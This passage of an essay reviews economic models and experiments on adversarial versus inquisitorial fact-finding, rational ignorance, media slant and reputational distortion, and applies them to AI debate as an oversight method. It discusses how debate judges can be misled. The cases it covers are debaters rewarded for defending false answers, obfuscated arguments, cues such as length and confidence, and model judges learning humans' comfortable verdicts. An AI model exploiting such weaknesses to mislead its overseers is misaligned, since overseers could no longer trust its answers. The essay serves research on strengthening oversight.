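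Finally, the judge must decide correctly once she has the information. The naive judge in the example reads the reports correctly and fails only at guessing what people have hidden from her. But a judge could see all the evidence and still rule against the farm. She might give double weight to any report on the factory's letterhead. If both reports favouring the factory carried it, she would count four to three for the factory. Or she might read every report correctly but live in a town that depends on the factory's taxes. In the threshold model of a judge with a stake, she rules against the farm if her stake is large enough, even though she knows the farm is right.

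The model is also generous about time. Kovařík and Carey's judge could go wrong simply because the debate ended too soon.

### Two procedures for settling a dispute

Only the parties in the river case had the evidence, but a court could send its own investigator to the river instead. Continental European courts lean towards this inquisitorial procedure, while English and American courts lean towards the adversarial one, in which the parties present the evidence to the judge. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two under an assumption that seems to favour the investigator, namely that the arbitrator's own inquiries would leave him as well informed, on average, as the two parties. In his model the adversarial procedure was still strictly better, because it lets the arbitrator assign the burden of proof.

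In a simplified example, a customer says that a machine was defective, the manufacturer denies it, and at the start both are equally likely to be right. The manufacturer has a 90% chance of holding proof of the truth and the customer a 30% chance, and each produces its proof only if it helps its own case. If the machine was sound, both stay silent only when the manufacturer lacks proof, which happens 10% of the time. If it was defective, both stay silent only when the customer lacks proof, which happens 70% of the time. Silence from both is therefore seven times as likely when the machine was defective, so the arbitrator should then rule for the customer, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

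The arbitrator then makes a mistake only when the machine was sound and the manufacturer could not prove it, which is 5% of all cases. An investigator with the parties' average chance of finding proof, 60%, has to guess in the other 40% of cases and is wrong in half of those, so the error rate is 20%. If the two parties each had a 60% chance, the adversarial procedure would also be wrong 20% of the time. Its advantage in this example comes entirely from one party being better informed and the arbitrator knowing which party was more likely to have proof.

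That is awkward for AI debate, where the debaters are often copies of the same model. They know roughly the same things, so the judge can't learn much from asking which of them should have been able to answer. Debate then has to rely on the debaters knowing more than the judge could find out alone, an advantage Shin deliberately ruled out for his parties.

Shin's comparison also leaves out how partisans exaggerate by choosing their best material. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the investigator's neutrality. In their model, the adversarial court uses the most favourable piece of evidence each side produces, while the inquisitorial court takes the average of a neutral sample. They find that neither court is better in general.

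As a rough illustration, suppose five estimates of a repair bill are $8,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $12,000. An investigator who averages all five gets $10,000, and so does an adversarial court that takes the midpoint of the two extremes. If the highest estimate is $22,000 instead, the average rises to $12,000 but the midpoint rises to $15,000, so a single outlier distorts the court's answer more. In the ordinary case, though, the court reaches the same answer as the investigator using two estimates instead of five.

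### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that a decision-maker may get a more thorough search for evidence from two people who each want a different answer than from one person who favors neither. Their argument applies when the decision-maker cannot observe how hard anyone searched and can reward people only based on the final decision.

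A hypothetical city is considering a tunnel. It will build if only favourable evidence turns up, cancel if only unfavourable evidence does, and postpone the decision if neither or both turn up. Searching for either kind of evidence costs the searcher 1 and succeeds 40% of the time.

Suppose the city hires one neutral investigator and pays a bonus whenever the findings lead it to build or to cancel. If he searches one side only, he earns the bonus 40% of the time. If he searches both, he earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, because a success on each side cancels out and leads to a postponement. His chance is then 48%, so the second search adds only eight percentage points. The bonus has to be 12.5 to make that search worth its cost. The city then pays 6 on average for work that costs 2.

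Now suppose the city hires one person to argue for the tunnel and another to argue against it, and pays each only if their side prevails. Each has a 24% chance of finding evidence when the opponent finds none. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make each search, and the city pays 2 on average, exactly what the work costs. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would get the neutral investigator to do both searches, but the two advocates would still search.

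If the neutral investigator finds evidence on both sides, he may also be tempted to hide the evidence for one side, which would lead the city to build or cancel when it should have waited. An advocate would hide the evidence against his side too, but his opponent has gone looking for it.

Much of this argument depends on paying agents according to the decision reached. An employer who could pay directly for each useful document would have less reason to hire partisans. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that also reward information, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

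This closely resembles debate training, which also rewards the debaters only through the verdict. But the incentive to search comes from the city's promise to act on the findings. If the mayor has already promised the tunnel to a builder, the tunnel's opponent has no reason to search, and its supporter will collect the bonus without searching.

### Tullock's objection

The economist Gordon Tullock, who studied the resources people spend competing for a prize, thought that adversarial trials wasted a great deal of effort. In most lawsuits one side deserves to lose, and it hires lawyers to lead the court to the wrong answer. Much of the money spent on adversarial trials therefore goes toward misleading the court, and the other side has to spend more to undo the damage. On his account, an inquisitorial court puts most of its resources into finding out what happened.

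A dispute between two parties over $100 illustrates the complaint. Each dollar the party in the right spends counts three times as much as a dollar the other spends, and a party's chance of winning equals its share of the weighted total. If each party spends whatever serves it best, both spend $18.75. The party in the right then wins 75% of the time, the same as if each had spent $1. Together they have spent more than a third of the sum in dispute without making the court any more accurate.

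Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, compared the two procedures in this tradition by varying how much weight a court gives to the judge's own inquiries. As that weight rises, the parties have less to gain from their own efforts, so they spend less. If the judge's inquiries had 60% of the weight in the example above, each party would spend 7.5 instead of 18.75.

Tullock and the defenders of advocacy disagree mainly about whether spending on it uncovers information. Spending only sways the judge in the contest model, but it is the only way to uncover anything in the tunnel example. Real advocates both sway judges and uncover facts, and neither model can be used to estimate how much they do of each. Debate shares the feature that Tullock disliked, since experimenters usually assign one debater to a false answer and reward it for being convincing. For an AI system, the money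 may matter less than the judge's time and the skill at defending falsehoods that debaters develop under such rewards.

### When lying is possible but costly

Most real evidence falls between an unforgeable certificate and mere talk. People can coach a witness or doctor their accounts, but this takes effort and is risky. In *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet model an arbiter who hears parties who can falsify evidence this way. The arbiter wants both accuracy and inexpensive proceedings. They find that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone.

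Suppose a court has to set damages and takes testimony at face value, and that exaggerating by d thousand dollars costs a party d²/20 thousand dollars. If only the claimant testifies, each extra thousand of exaggeration adds a thousand to the award, so the claimant does best by exaggerating by 10 thousand, at a cost of 5 thousand. If both sides testify and the court averages their figures, each extra thousand moves the award by only 500 dollars, so each side exaggerates by 5 thousand, at a cost of 1.25 thousand. The two exaggerations cancel out, and the court arrives at the true figure.

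The two lies cancel only because lying costs both sides the same. If the claimant can do it at half the cost, the claimant exaggerates by 10 thousand and the defendant still by 5 thousand, so the award is 2.5 thousand too high. A court that knew these costs could correct for this by adjusting each side's figure for the exaggeration it expected. Otherwise, it would systematically favour the side that could lie at lower cost.

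Hearing both sides is not always worth the cost, either. In Emons and Fluet's model, the arbiter hears both parties when the fixed cost of testifying is low, one when it is moderate, and neither when it is high. A companion paper, *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, lets the parties decide whether to testify, and they never both do. If the evidence strongly favours one party, that party testifies. If the evidence is close to what the arbiter expected, neither does. So the two sides may never argue against each other unless the rules require it, as they do in AI debates.

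In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico doubts that courts should insist on unforgeable evidence even where they can get it. In his model, a person's fine depends on the evidence presented, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the person behaved. For example, a careful company can assemble its safety records more cheaply than a careless one can invent them. That expected difference gives companies a reason to be careful, and finding the truth has no direct role in deterrence. A judge of debates does need to find the truth, but debate similarly depends on false positions being harder to defend than true ones. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie amounts to a guess that they are.

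### Two laboratory tests

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures by giving one participant a discreditable fact to hide. They called the party who deserved to lose Mr. Wrong and the party who deserved to win Mr. Right. Under the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled how the facts came out, and a referee stayed passive until the verdict. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee controlled the questioning, and the parties were only interested witnesses.

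The inquisitorial procedure brought out the discrediting fact more often and produced more accurate verdicts when only Mr. Wrong knew the fact, but the adversarial procedure did better on both counts when Mr. Right had a clue about it. This is probably because an opponent with a clue knows what to ask, while one without a clue has no advantage over the referee. Debate fails in much the same way against the obfuscated arguments described earlier, because the honest debater knows that something is wrong but cannot tell where.

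In some cases in the same experiments, the decisive fact never came out. Shin's theory predicts that the judge will then consider who could have produced the missing evidence and rule against that party. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, report that their judges did not reason this way. Adversarial judges were more inclined than inquisitorial ones to split the disputed amount equally. Inquisitorial judges were also more accurate in these cases, contrary to what Shin's model implies. In the example of the defective machine, an equal split would ignore odds of seven to one.

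Block and colleagues test whether a party can correct an error when it lacks some of the evidence. They assume that a referee outside the dispute will use a decisive fact properly once it appears.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, dropped a different assumption by letting the speakers lie. Their judges were 324 students solving multiple-choice math problems from a university entrance test. Each had 60 seconds to choose between two answers, and won 50 cents if right or lost 50 cents if wrong. A control group worked alone. The others first heard from two fellow students, the "experts", who had seen the correct answer.

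One expert earned 50 cents for every judge who chose correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who chose wrongly. The other had the opposite incentives. A typical session had 11 judges, so each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The judges knew that one expert was an ally and the other an adversary, but not which was which. The experimenters drew new experts for each problem so that nobody could build a reputation.

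In theory the judges should have ignored both experts, since an expert could say only "a" or "b", which gave them no basis for choosing. Boudreau and McCubbins then added penalties for lying, or a chance that the experimenter would replace false statements with true ones. In another variation, each expert had three opportunities to give reasons for an answer and respond to the other's.

| Condition | Change in experts' chance of telling the truth, against competition alone | Change in judges' chance of a correct answer, against working alone |
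|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 points |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 points | +51 points |
| $5 penalty for lying | +45 points | +50 points |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 points | +56 points |
| 50% chance of correction | +5 points (not significant) | +23 points |
| 50% chance of correction, with a $1 penalty if caught | +41 points | +46 points |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 points (not significant) | +44 points |

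The gain from competition alone is uncertain, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 28 points. It also came mostly from problems where both experts told the truth. Judges seem to have trusted the experts whenever they agreed, which raised the judges' chance of being right by 37 points. Trusting agreement worked because adversaries sometimes told the truth with no obvious benefit to themselves, and both experts lied about the same problem only twice. Judges could not use this rule in a debate that assigns the two sides opposite answers.

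Penalties had a much larger effect, and even the $1 penalty was enough, although an adversary who fooled everyone stood to gain $5.50. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that lying may not be worth a $1 penalty when the adversary expects most judges to solve the problem anyway. But the experimenters could fine liars only because they knew the answers, and a supervisor who needs debate does not. Once both experts tell the truth, they are no longer really competing, and the judge only has to copy what they say.

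The exchange of reasons is much closer to AI debate, and its result is the most encouraging for debate. Allies always told the truth and adversaries always lied, so the judges heard two conflicting answers every time. They still improved by 44 points, or by 43 when each expert had to pay a dollar to speak. The judges had no honest majority or threat of punishment to help them, so the improvement must have come from the reasons themselves. Mathematics probably made this easier than other subjects would. A student who cannot find a solution in a minute can often recognise one, and a step of arithmetic that anyone can check is almost as good as an unforgeable document.

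Judges who can't check the reasons may gain much less. In a follow-up paper, *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that competing testimony alone did not help unsophisticated participants decide as though they were sophisticated. Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge did better because the farm could show her real laboratory reports, while these participants had only two people's word.

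In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, both experts were free to lie, but one of them gained whenever a judge answered correctly, and so did the judge. A right answer left a judge only one dollar better off than a wrong one, so an extra dollar for choosing "a" would have made "a" at least as profitable as "b" on every problem, however strong the case for "b".

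## Why an audience may have little reason to want the truth

Most people who listen to a public argument gain far less from judging it correctly than the dollar Boudreau and McCubbins's judges had at stake. Economists have proposed that such listeners might not reward the truth because finding it takes more effort than it is worth to them, or because they would rather go on believing something else.

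### What one vote is worth

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumes that people gather information only while the next piece is worth more to them than the time and money they spend on it. A voter gains from knowing which party is better only if her own vote settles the election. Suppose the better party's policies would be worth $10,000 to her, and her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million. Voting correctly is then worth a tenth of a cent to her on average, which is less than even a minute of her time is worth. Downs concludes that political ignorance is a rational response to life in a large democracy and doesn't prove that voters are apathetic.

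Most voters would benefit if the whole electorate were well informed, because parties would have to serve them better. But each voter would get that benefit whether or not she studied, and she could not produce it alone, so she has little reason to study. Economists call this rational ignorance. In a book passage that Cafe Hayek (2017) quotes, Downs says that an election in which everyone reasons this way does not reflect "the true consent of the governed".

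Surveys partly support the prediction. Caplan cites figures in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* showing that 94% of American adults knew that a president's term lasts four years, but only 52% knew that each state has two senators, and 39% could name both of their own.

However, this arithmetic counts only the voter's own gain. If 100 million people would each gain $10,000 and she values a stranger's gain at a thousandth of her own, voting correctly is worth about $100 to her, which would justify an evening's reading. A tenth of a cent also cannot explain why people take the trouble to vote, so many of them must have some other motive. Judging by the survey figures, that motive leads people to vote more reliably than to study the issues.

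Downs accepts that some people will inform themselves anyway, because they enjoy it, expect a very close result or want to influence other voters or the government. Lobbyists have to know a subject well enough to answer their opponents. Few people have the resources to learn that much, so each person who does can expect to make a difference. These people tend to earn their living in the field. Downs uses this to explain tariffs that help a few producers at the expense of many consumers. It also makes it harder to choose judges for a debate, since the people with the best reason to understand a question often have a stake in the answer.

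Debate makes learning easier, because two advocates do the research and the judge only has to follow them. But Downs points out that even free information takes time to absorb, and a judge who hears both sides has more of it to absorb.

### When a false belief costs nothing

People who know little about a subject ought to be unsure about it, but many voters who know little about politics are certain of their views and treat contrary evidence as a threat. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001), Caplan explains this with the idea of rational irrationality. He suggests that people choose how carefully to reason as well as how much to learn. If a belief is pleasant and being wrong about it does them no harm, otherwise intelligent people may stop examining it. A doctor might like to think that he operates just as well when drunk, but lawsuits would make that belief expensive.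 He can vote because of a weak economic argument and lose nothing.

Suppose the voter in the earlier example gets a dollar's worth of comfort from believing that party A is better, while the evidence favours party B. Voting for the wrong party costs her a tenth of a cent on average. If someone she trusts offered to tell her the truth in one sentence, free of charge, she would decline, because she would give up a dollar's worth of comfort to gain a tenth of a cent. She would want the truth only if her chance of deciding the election rose above one in 10,000. A voter who was merely ignorant would accept the offer, because the information has some small value and she has no comforting belief to lose.

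The voter who enjoys her belief has a stake in keeping it. In the threshold model from earlier, s is $1 divided by $0.001, or 1,000, and no evidence is enough once s reaches 1. A good debate could therefore change the ignorant voter's vote but not hers.

In Caplan's example, a protectionist trade policy leaves every voter $1,000 worse off, but believing in it gives each voter $10 of satisfaction. As long as each has less than a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, they will all believe in the policy and vote for it, and each will lose $990 on net. An audience can therefore be unanimously wrong about a question that any member would have answered correctly if deciding alone.

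Critics dispute that people hold comfortable beliefs on purpose. Caplan assumes that, on some level, people know how much they lose by holding them. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* objects that he has no evidence for this, and that plain, unchosen ignorance explains the public's economic mistakes. The dispute matters for debate because unchosen ignorance is the kind that two well-informed advocates could cure. A record of votes cannot settle it, just as it cannot settle whether a judge has a hidden stake. Paying people for accuracy might, because payment gives someone who has been indulging a belief a reason to drop it but gives an ignorant person no new information.

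### Newspapers for readers who like to be right

If listeners enjoy hearing that they are right, the people who compete for their attention have a reason to tell them so. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models what newspapers would then print. The newspapers in the model slant a story by leaving things out. When unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, two papers can slant the news in opposite directions without printing anything false. One can run a headline about fears of recession and report 200,000 more people out of work. The other can announce a turnaround and say that the rate has inched up by just 0.2 points.

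Suppose the facts of a story sit at a point d on a scale from bad news to good, a reader's belief sits at b, and the newspaper reports n. The reader dislikes slant, which costs her c(n − d)², and also dislikes contradiction, which costs her k(n − b)². The report she likes best is a weighted average of the facts and her belief:

n = (cd + kb)/(c + k).

A reader who wants only accuracy has k = 0, so the best report for her is d. Even a newspaper with no rivals then prints the facts, and competition only lowers its price. If c and k are equal, the reader prefers a report halfway between the facts and her belief. The table shows what newspapers print for such readers when the facts are at 0.

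| Readers' beliefs | One newspaper reports | Two newspapers report |
|---|---|---|
| All at +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 and +0.5 |
| Spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0 | −0.75 and +0.75 |

When readers share the same prejudices, adding a second newspaper does not change the slant of the news. If the second paper printed something closer to the facts, readers would enjoy it less and stay with the first. The two papers therefore print equally slanted news and compete on price. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this on subjects such as foreign countries and crime, where most of a paper's readers agree.

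When readers disagree, competition makes the slant worse. The optimistic paper prints +0.75, although even its most optimistic reader would prefer +0.5. It goes that far to avoid a price war, because papers with similar slants have to undercut each other to win the readers in the middle, while papers far apart can charge more. Suppose both start by printing exactly what the most extreme reader on their side wants. If one then moves out to 0.75, its share of readers falls from 50% to about 46%, but it can charge about 15% more. An owner of both papers would have no rival to avoid, so neither paper would go beyond what the most extreme readers want.

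Someone who reads both newspapers may still be well informed. The optimistic one leaves out bad news and the pessimistic one leaves out good news, so between them they print all the facts. If both slanted in the same direction, the second would add little or nothing. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does. Reading both helps in this way only if newspapers omit facts without inventing any, the same condition Milgrom and Roberts needed for their naive judge.

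By Downs's reasoning, few people will pay for a second newspaper and find the time to read it. A debate makes every judge hear both sides, which is probably its greatest advantage over ordinary public argument. That advantage also depends on assigning the debaters opposite answers, a rule that markets lack. The two newspapers take opposite sides only because their readers do. Two debaters before a single judge are more like newspapers whose readers all agree, and without the rule both might choose the answer the judge already believed. But the rule does not stop debaters from pitching their cases to the judge's beliefs, or a judge who has heard both sides from picking the answer she likes.

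Evidence from newspapers gives the theory moderate support. *What Drives Media Slant?* (2007) examined American daily papers, and according to The Economist's *A Biased Market*, readers' political views explained about a fifth of the measured slant and ownership almost none. This fits a market in which readers' tastes matter more than owners' opinions, though it leaves most of the slant unexplained. It also doesn't show that readers want comfort, because a reader who thought the paper she agreed with was more accurate would buy the same paper.

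### What listeners pay for and what they applaud

Governments regulate many goods because buyers cannot judge their quality, sellers mislead buyers, or the goods harm other people. In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, Ronald Coase (1974) asked why intellectuals who favour such rules for goods reject them for ideas. He argued that if these are good reasons to intervene in a market, they apply at least as strongly to ideas. According to the legal scholar Geoffrey Stone, Coase had in mind Justice Holmes's claim that "the best test of truth" is a thought's power to win acceptance in the market.

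Someone who adopts a bad idea about trade may never find out that it is bad, whereas someone who buys a bad kettle finds out when it leaks. The harm from the bad idea is also shared with everyone else. But Coase's comparison of the markets for goods and ideas is an argument for consistency, and it can support opposite conclusions. IEA's *Ronald Coase* emphasizes deception and public ignorance as problems for free speech, while Mullainathan and Shleifer list Coase among economists who expect competition to make the news more accurate. A formal debate is a heavily regulated market for ideas, since its designer decides who speaks, for how long and on which side. Coase's comparison gives no guidance on which of those rules help.

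In *Applaud Info, Not Agreement*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson endorses Caplan's complaint that audiences at presidential debates applaud whatever they already agree with, which encourages candidates to hide anything that might challenge their listeners. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Hanson says that conversation is more plausibly about showing off one's abilities than about passing on information. In *Debate is not about Debate*, Kling quotes Hanson's argument that intellectuals usually market their views separately, much as firms advertise without mentioning competing products.

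In those passages, Hanson offers observations but no measurements. If he is right that the two sides seldom answer each other, then the failures of public argument are weak evidence against formal debate, where the sides have to respond to each other. The applause is more worrying, because speakers in a presidential debate still learn to say what the audience likes, even with opposing speakers, equal time and an audience that hears both sides.

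### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that add up

The best-known defence of ignorant audiences, which Caplan describes and rejects, is that their mistakes cancel out. Suppose a million people vote, and only 100,000 of them know anything about the question. The other 900,000 each toss a coin, so their votes usually split evenly to within a couple of thousand. If the informed voters favour the right answer by 60,000 to 40,000, their margin of 20,000 decides the result. Caplan says economists find this argument especially persuasive because they are used to treating ignorance as random error.

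If the 900,000 lean towards the wrong answer by 51% to 49%, it gets a lead of 18,000 votes, and the informed voters have to favour the right answer by more than 59% to 41% to overcome it. A larger audience doesn't help, because the lead grows in proportion. Rational ignorance alone gives no reason to expect a lean in either direction, whereas rational irrationality predicts one whenever many people find the same belief comforting.

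Caplan's main evidence that such biases exist is a 1996 survey in which 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans answered the same questions. The groups differed by more than chance would explain on 34 of the 37 questions. For example, 89% of the economists attributed that year's jump in oil prices to supply and demand, compared with 26% of the public. The gap shows public error only if the economists were right. Caplan found that neither income nor political ideology explained it, but he concedes that economists could be wrong for some other reason. Critics have also questioned the size of the gap, and Caplan replies that it is much larger than the gap between the far left and far right of the American public. Even a real and large bias would not show that people had chosen it, since people who know nothing about trade can all be fooled by the same bad argument.

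Another defence is that people can rely on cues. In Downs's model, voters compare party ideologies instead of studying every policy, and this works because a party that abandons its ideology loses their trust. Voters could also reject any proposal they don't understand, as a wary buyer turns down a used car. Caplan answers that voters rarely do this, and he suspects that many want to be fooled.

Cues are less reliable in AI debate. Voters can hold a party's record against it, but two copies of the same model arguing opposite sides have the same record. A debater can produce the remaining cues, such as length, fluency and confidence, at will. In Kenton and colleagues' early training runs, for example, the critiques kept getting longer.

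### A judge whose verdict decides the matter

A voter loses little by being wrong because her vote almost never decides anything. Both theories can also apply to a judge whose verdict decides the case, if the consequences of her mistake fall on other people. A listener's expected loss from an error is the loss she would suffer if the error had consequences, multiplied by the chance that it does. The table compares three people who would each get a dollar's worth of comfort from the wrong answer. The rater in the last row judges debates for a wage, and a supervisor checks one verdict in 50 and deducts $2 for a mistake.

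| Listener | Own loss | Chance of suffering it | Average cost of an error | Stake s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | $10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 cents | 1,000 |
| Patient choosing her own treatment | $10,000 | Certain | $10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Hired rater | $2 | 1 in 50 | 4 cents | 25 |

The dollar hardly affects the patient, who will reject the comforting answer if she thinks it even slightly less likely to be right than the other. The rater's verdict may decide the debate just as the patient's choice decides her treatment, but at s = 25 no evidence will persuade the rater to reject the comforting answer. At the same rate of checking, the deduction would have to exceed $50 before any evidence could.

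On most questions, such as whether a particular program contains a bug, few raters would find one answer more comforting than another, so rational irrationality should matter mainly for politics, morals and the rater's own profession. Rational ignorance applies more widely. Suppose ten more minutes of reading would raise the rater's chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 90%. That would save 1.2 cents in expected deductions, and a rater who earns a fixed sum per verdict would earn more by moving on to the next debate. Conscience and pride in the work may keep raters careful anyway, as they do in many jobs where nobody checks everything.

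A panel of judges cancels some random mistakes, but it can also bring back the voter's problem. Suppose judges care about getting the outcome right, and each of the others independently has a 60% chance of ruling for A. A judge who joins ten others then decides the result about 20% of the time. With 100 others, she decides it about 1% of the time, and with 1,000, about one time in 29 billion. Paying each judge for her own accuracy avoids this problem, because her reward no longer depends on whether her verdict decides the result.

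Neither theory applies directly to an AI judge, because both explain mistakes by what a person saves or enjoys by making them. But the company that runs the judge pays for its computing time, and may limit how much of each debate it reads for the same reason that a voter skips the news. A model trained to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, would also learn to give the comfortable answer wherever the people in its training examples did. Fining those people for wrong verdicts might have changed their answers, but the model gets no comfort from its own, so correcting it would take different examples or a different training reward.

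## How concern for reputation distorts speakers and judges

A judge who wants the right answer, has done the reading and has no emotional preference for either side may still give a verdict she believes is wrong, because of what people would think of her for giving the right one. Reputation is a stake, like money, but how much of it a judge or speaker stands to gain or lose depends on what observers infer from the verdict or report. Even when it is true, they can reasonably infer something damaging about the person who gave it.

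### When the truth sounds like prejudice

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) describes a social scientist who advises a policy maker on race-based affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that the programme is a poor remedy for racism. A racist adviser would oppose it too, whatever the evidence. If she gives her honest opinion, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist, and if she cares enough about avoiding that impression, she will recommend the programme.

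For example, suppose that a programme is equally likely to help or to do harm, and that an adviser's evidence points the right way 75% of the time. The policy maker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest and a 50% chance that the adviser is biased. Honest advisers report what they found, while biased ones always report harm. After the decision, everyone learns whether the programme helped or did harm. The table gives the policy maker's final estimate of the chance that the adviser is honest.

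| Adviser's report | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The programme does harm | 43% | 20% |
| The programme helps | 100% | 100% |

An adviser who correctly reports harm still loses some reputation, though less than if she had been wrong, because biased advisers always report harm and honest ones do so only when their evidence supports it. An adviser who wrongly reports that the programme helps loses none, because a biased adviser would never say so.

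Morris's adviser may care about her reputation only because she wants good policy, now and later. With a reputation of 43%, her next report of harm, about some other policy, would raise the policy maker's estimate from 50% to just 57%, whereas a fully trusted adviser would raise it to 75%. She may therefore lie today so that he believes her tomorrow. With these numbers, the temptation is weak. If the loss from a decision grows with the square of its error, honest reporting breaks down only when the next decision matters about twelve times as much as the current one. Morris notes that concern for reputation destroys all the information in her report only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. A long career gives an honest adviser time to earn trust by telling the truth, but it also makes one early lie a small sacrifice for earning trust sooner.

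Once honest advisers start to avoid reporting harm, their reasons for avoiding it grow stronger. Anyone who still reports harm looks even more biased, and a false report that the programme helps does less immediate damage because such reports now tell the policy maker less. Morris proves that if the future matters enough, the policy maker learns nothing from either report.

Concern for reputation also has benefits in this model. It can lead a biased adviser to sometimes tell the truth to protect her influence, and it lets the policy maker learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm, depending on the model's parameters.

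The harm depends on the adviser's evidence being an expert impression that she can't later prove. If she could prove what she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. The harm also depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. If some lean each way and there are only two possible reports, honest advisers can tell the truth without looking biased. The pressure can even reverse. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) identifies circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take an offensive position to protect their reputations.

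Debate protects the debaters from this problem by assigning their positions, so a debater who argues that a programme does harm reveals nothing about its own leanings. But the judge chooses her verdict, and people who see the verdict without the debate may draw the same conclusion about her that the policy maker drew about the social scientist.

### When accuracy looks like incompetence

The newspaper readers in the previous section bought slanted news because they liked news that agreed with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that slant can arise even when readers just want accurate news, because they judge a source's accuracy partly by what they already believe.

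Suppose an audience gives answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B a 20% chance. A good source always reports the truth, a poor one flips a coin, and the audience thinks a given source is equally likely to be either. Out of 100 sources, 50 are good, and on average 10 of those report B. Of the 50 poor ones, 25 report B. Only 10 of the 35 sources that report B are therefore good, so reporting B lowers a source's reputation from 50% to 29%. The other 40 good sources and 25 poor ones report A, so reporting A raises a source's reputation to 62%.

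The audience is reasoning correctly. A report lowers a source's standing whenever untrustworthy sources make it more often than trustworthy ones, as happened to the social scientist. But this gives a source that knows B is true a reason to report A. The poor sources would also do better to report A more often instead of flipping coins. If they reported A 80% of the time, they would match the good sources, and neither report would affect anyone's reputation. A poor source that found real evidence for B would then often have to suppress it to keep reporting A as often as the good sources do.

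Concern for reputation distorts reports less if the audience later learns which answer was right. The table shows the reputation each report earns in the earlier example of coin-flipping sources.

| Report | Truth never comes out | Truth comes out: A | Truth comes out: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 67% | 0% |
| B | 29% | 0% | 67% |

A source that knows B is true gains 33 points of reputation by reporting A if the audience never finds out, and loses 67 if it does. The source therefore does better to report B once the chance of disclosure exceeds about one in three, even if disclosure remains unlikely.

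Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias where consumers receive independent evidence about the truth, and they present several kinds of empirical evidence that fit the prediction. They also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a second newspaper doesn't reduce bias when readers share a prejudice, because those readers don't want to be corrected. Readers who want accuracy can check one outlet's report against a rival's. An opposing debater can provide a similar check within minutes, but only if the judge can verify what the debater shows her.

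### Agreeing with the person who checks

A hired judge usually has a superior who assesses her work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that when firms reward workers based on a supervisor's subjective evaluation, workers have a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. They have this reason even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery, because it comes from the firm's need to reward effort when it cannot observe the quality of the work directly.

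Robin Hanson sets out the reasoning in *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of her own. An employee can work to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward him only for coming close to her estimate.

Suppose the number is the cost of repairing a bridge, the boss privately guesses $10 million, and the employee's careful study gives $14 million. If the employee doesn't know the boss's guess, he does best to report $14 million, because her guess is probably near the truth and his study is his best evidence of what the truth is. So the scheme works as long as she keeps her guess secret. If he finds out what she guessed, he does best to report $10 million, and she learns nothing from his study. He also has a reason to spend his time finding out what she thinks instead of inspecting the bridge.

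The rater in the previous section lost $2 for each mistake her supervisor caught. That penalty works as intended only if the supervisor can recognise a mistake. On questions that need debate, the supervisor may have only her own opinion to compare with the rater's verdict. Suppose a debate leaves the rater 70% sure that B is right, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that her supervisor favours A. By her estimate, a verdict for A has an 80% chance of matching the supervisor's opinion, and a verdict for B has only a 20% chance. More frequent checks would strengthen her reason to rule for A. Paying raters for agreeing with one another has a similar weakness, because each rater then has to guess what the others will say.

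Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that in Prendergast's setting an optimally designed contract can get both full effort and truthful reports. This weakens the claim that conformity is unavoidable, though a simple rule that pays for agreement would still produce it.

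Hanson has a different objection. In the model, a sensible boss would hide her opinion until the employee had reported, but bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. He suggests this is because their own bosses would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with her. If he is right, concealing the supervisor's opinion would be an easy remedy that supervisors have little wish to adopt.

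Competition doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Cummins and Nyman (2013) model a contest in which employees gather private information, make investment decisions and compete for a prize. They find that the contest can turn employees into yes-men whose decisions agree too closely with preconceived notions, and that individual contracts reduce the problem. Debate also gives a prize to one of two competitors, but because they are assigned opposite answers, they can't both simply adopt the judge's preconception.

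### Judges who want to look able

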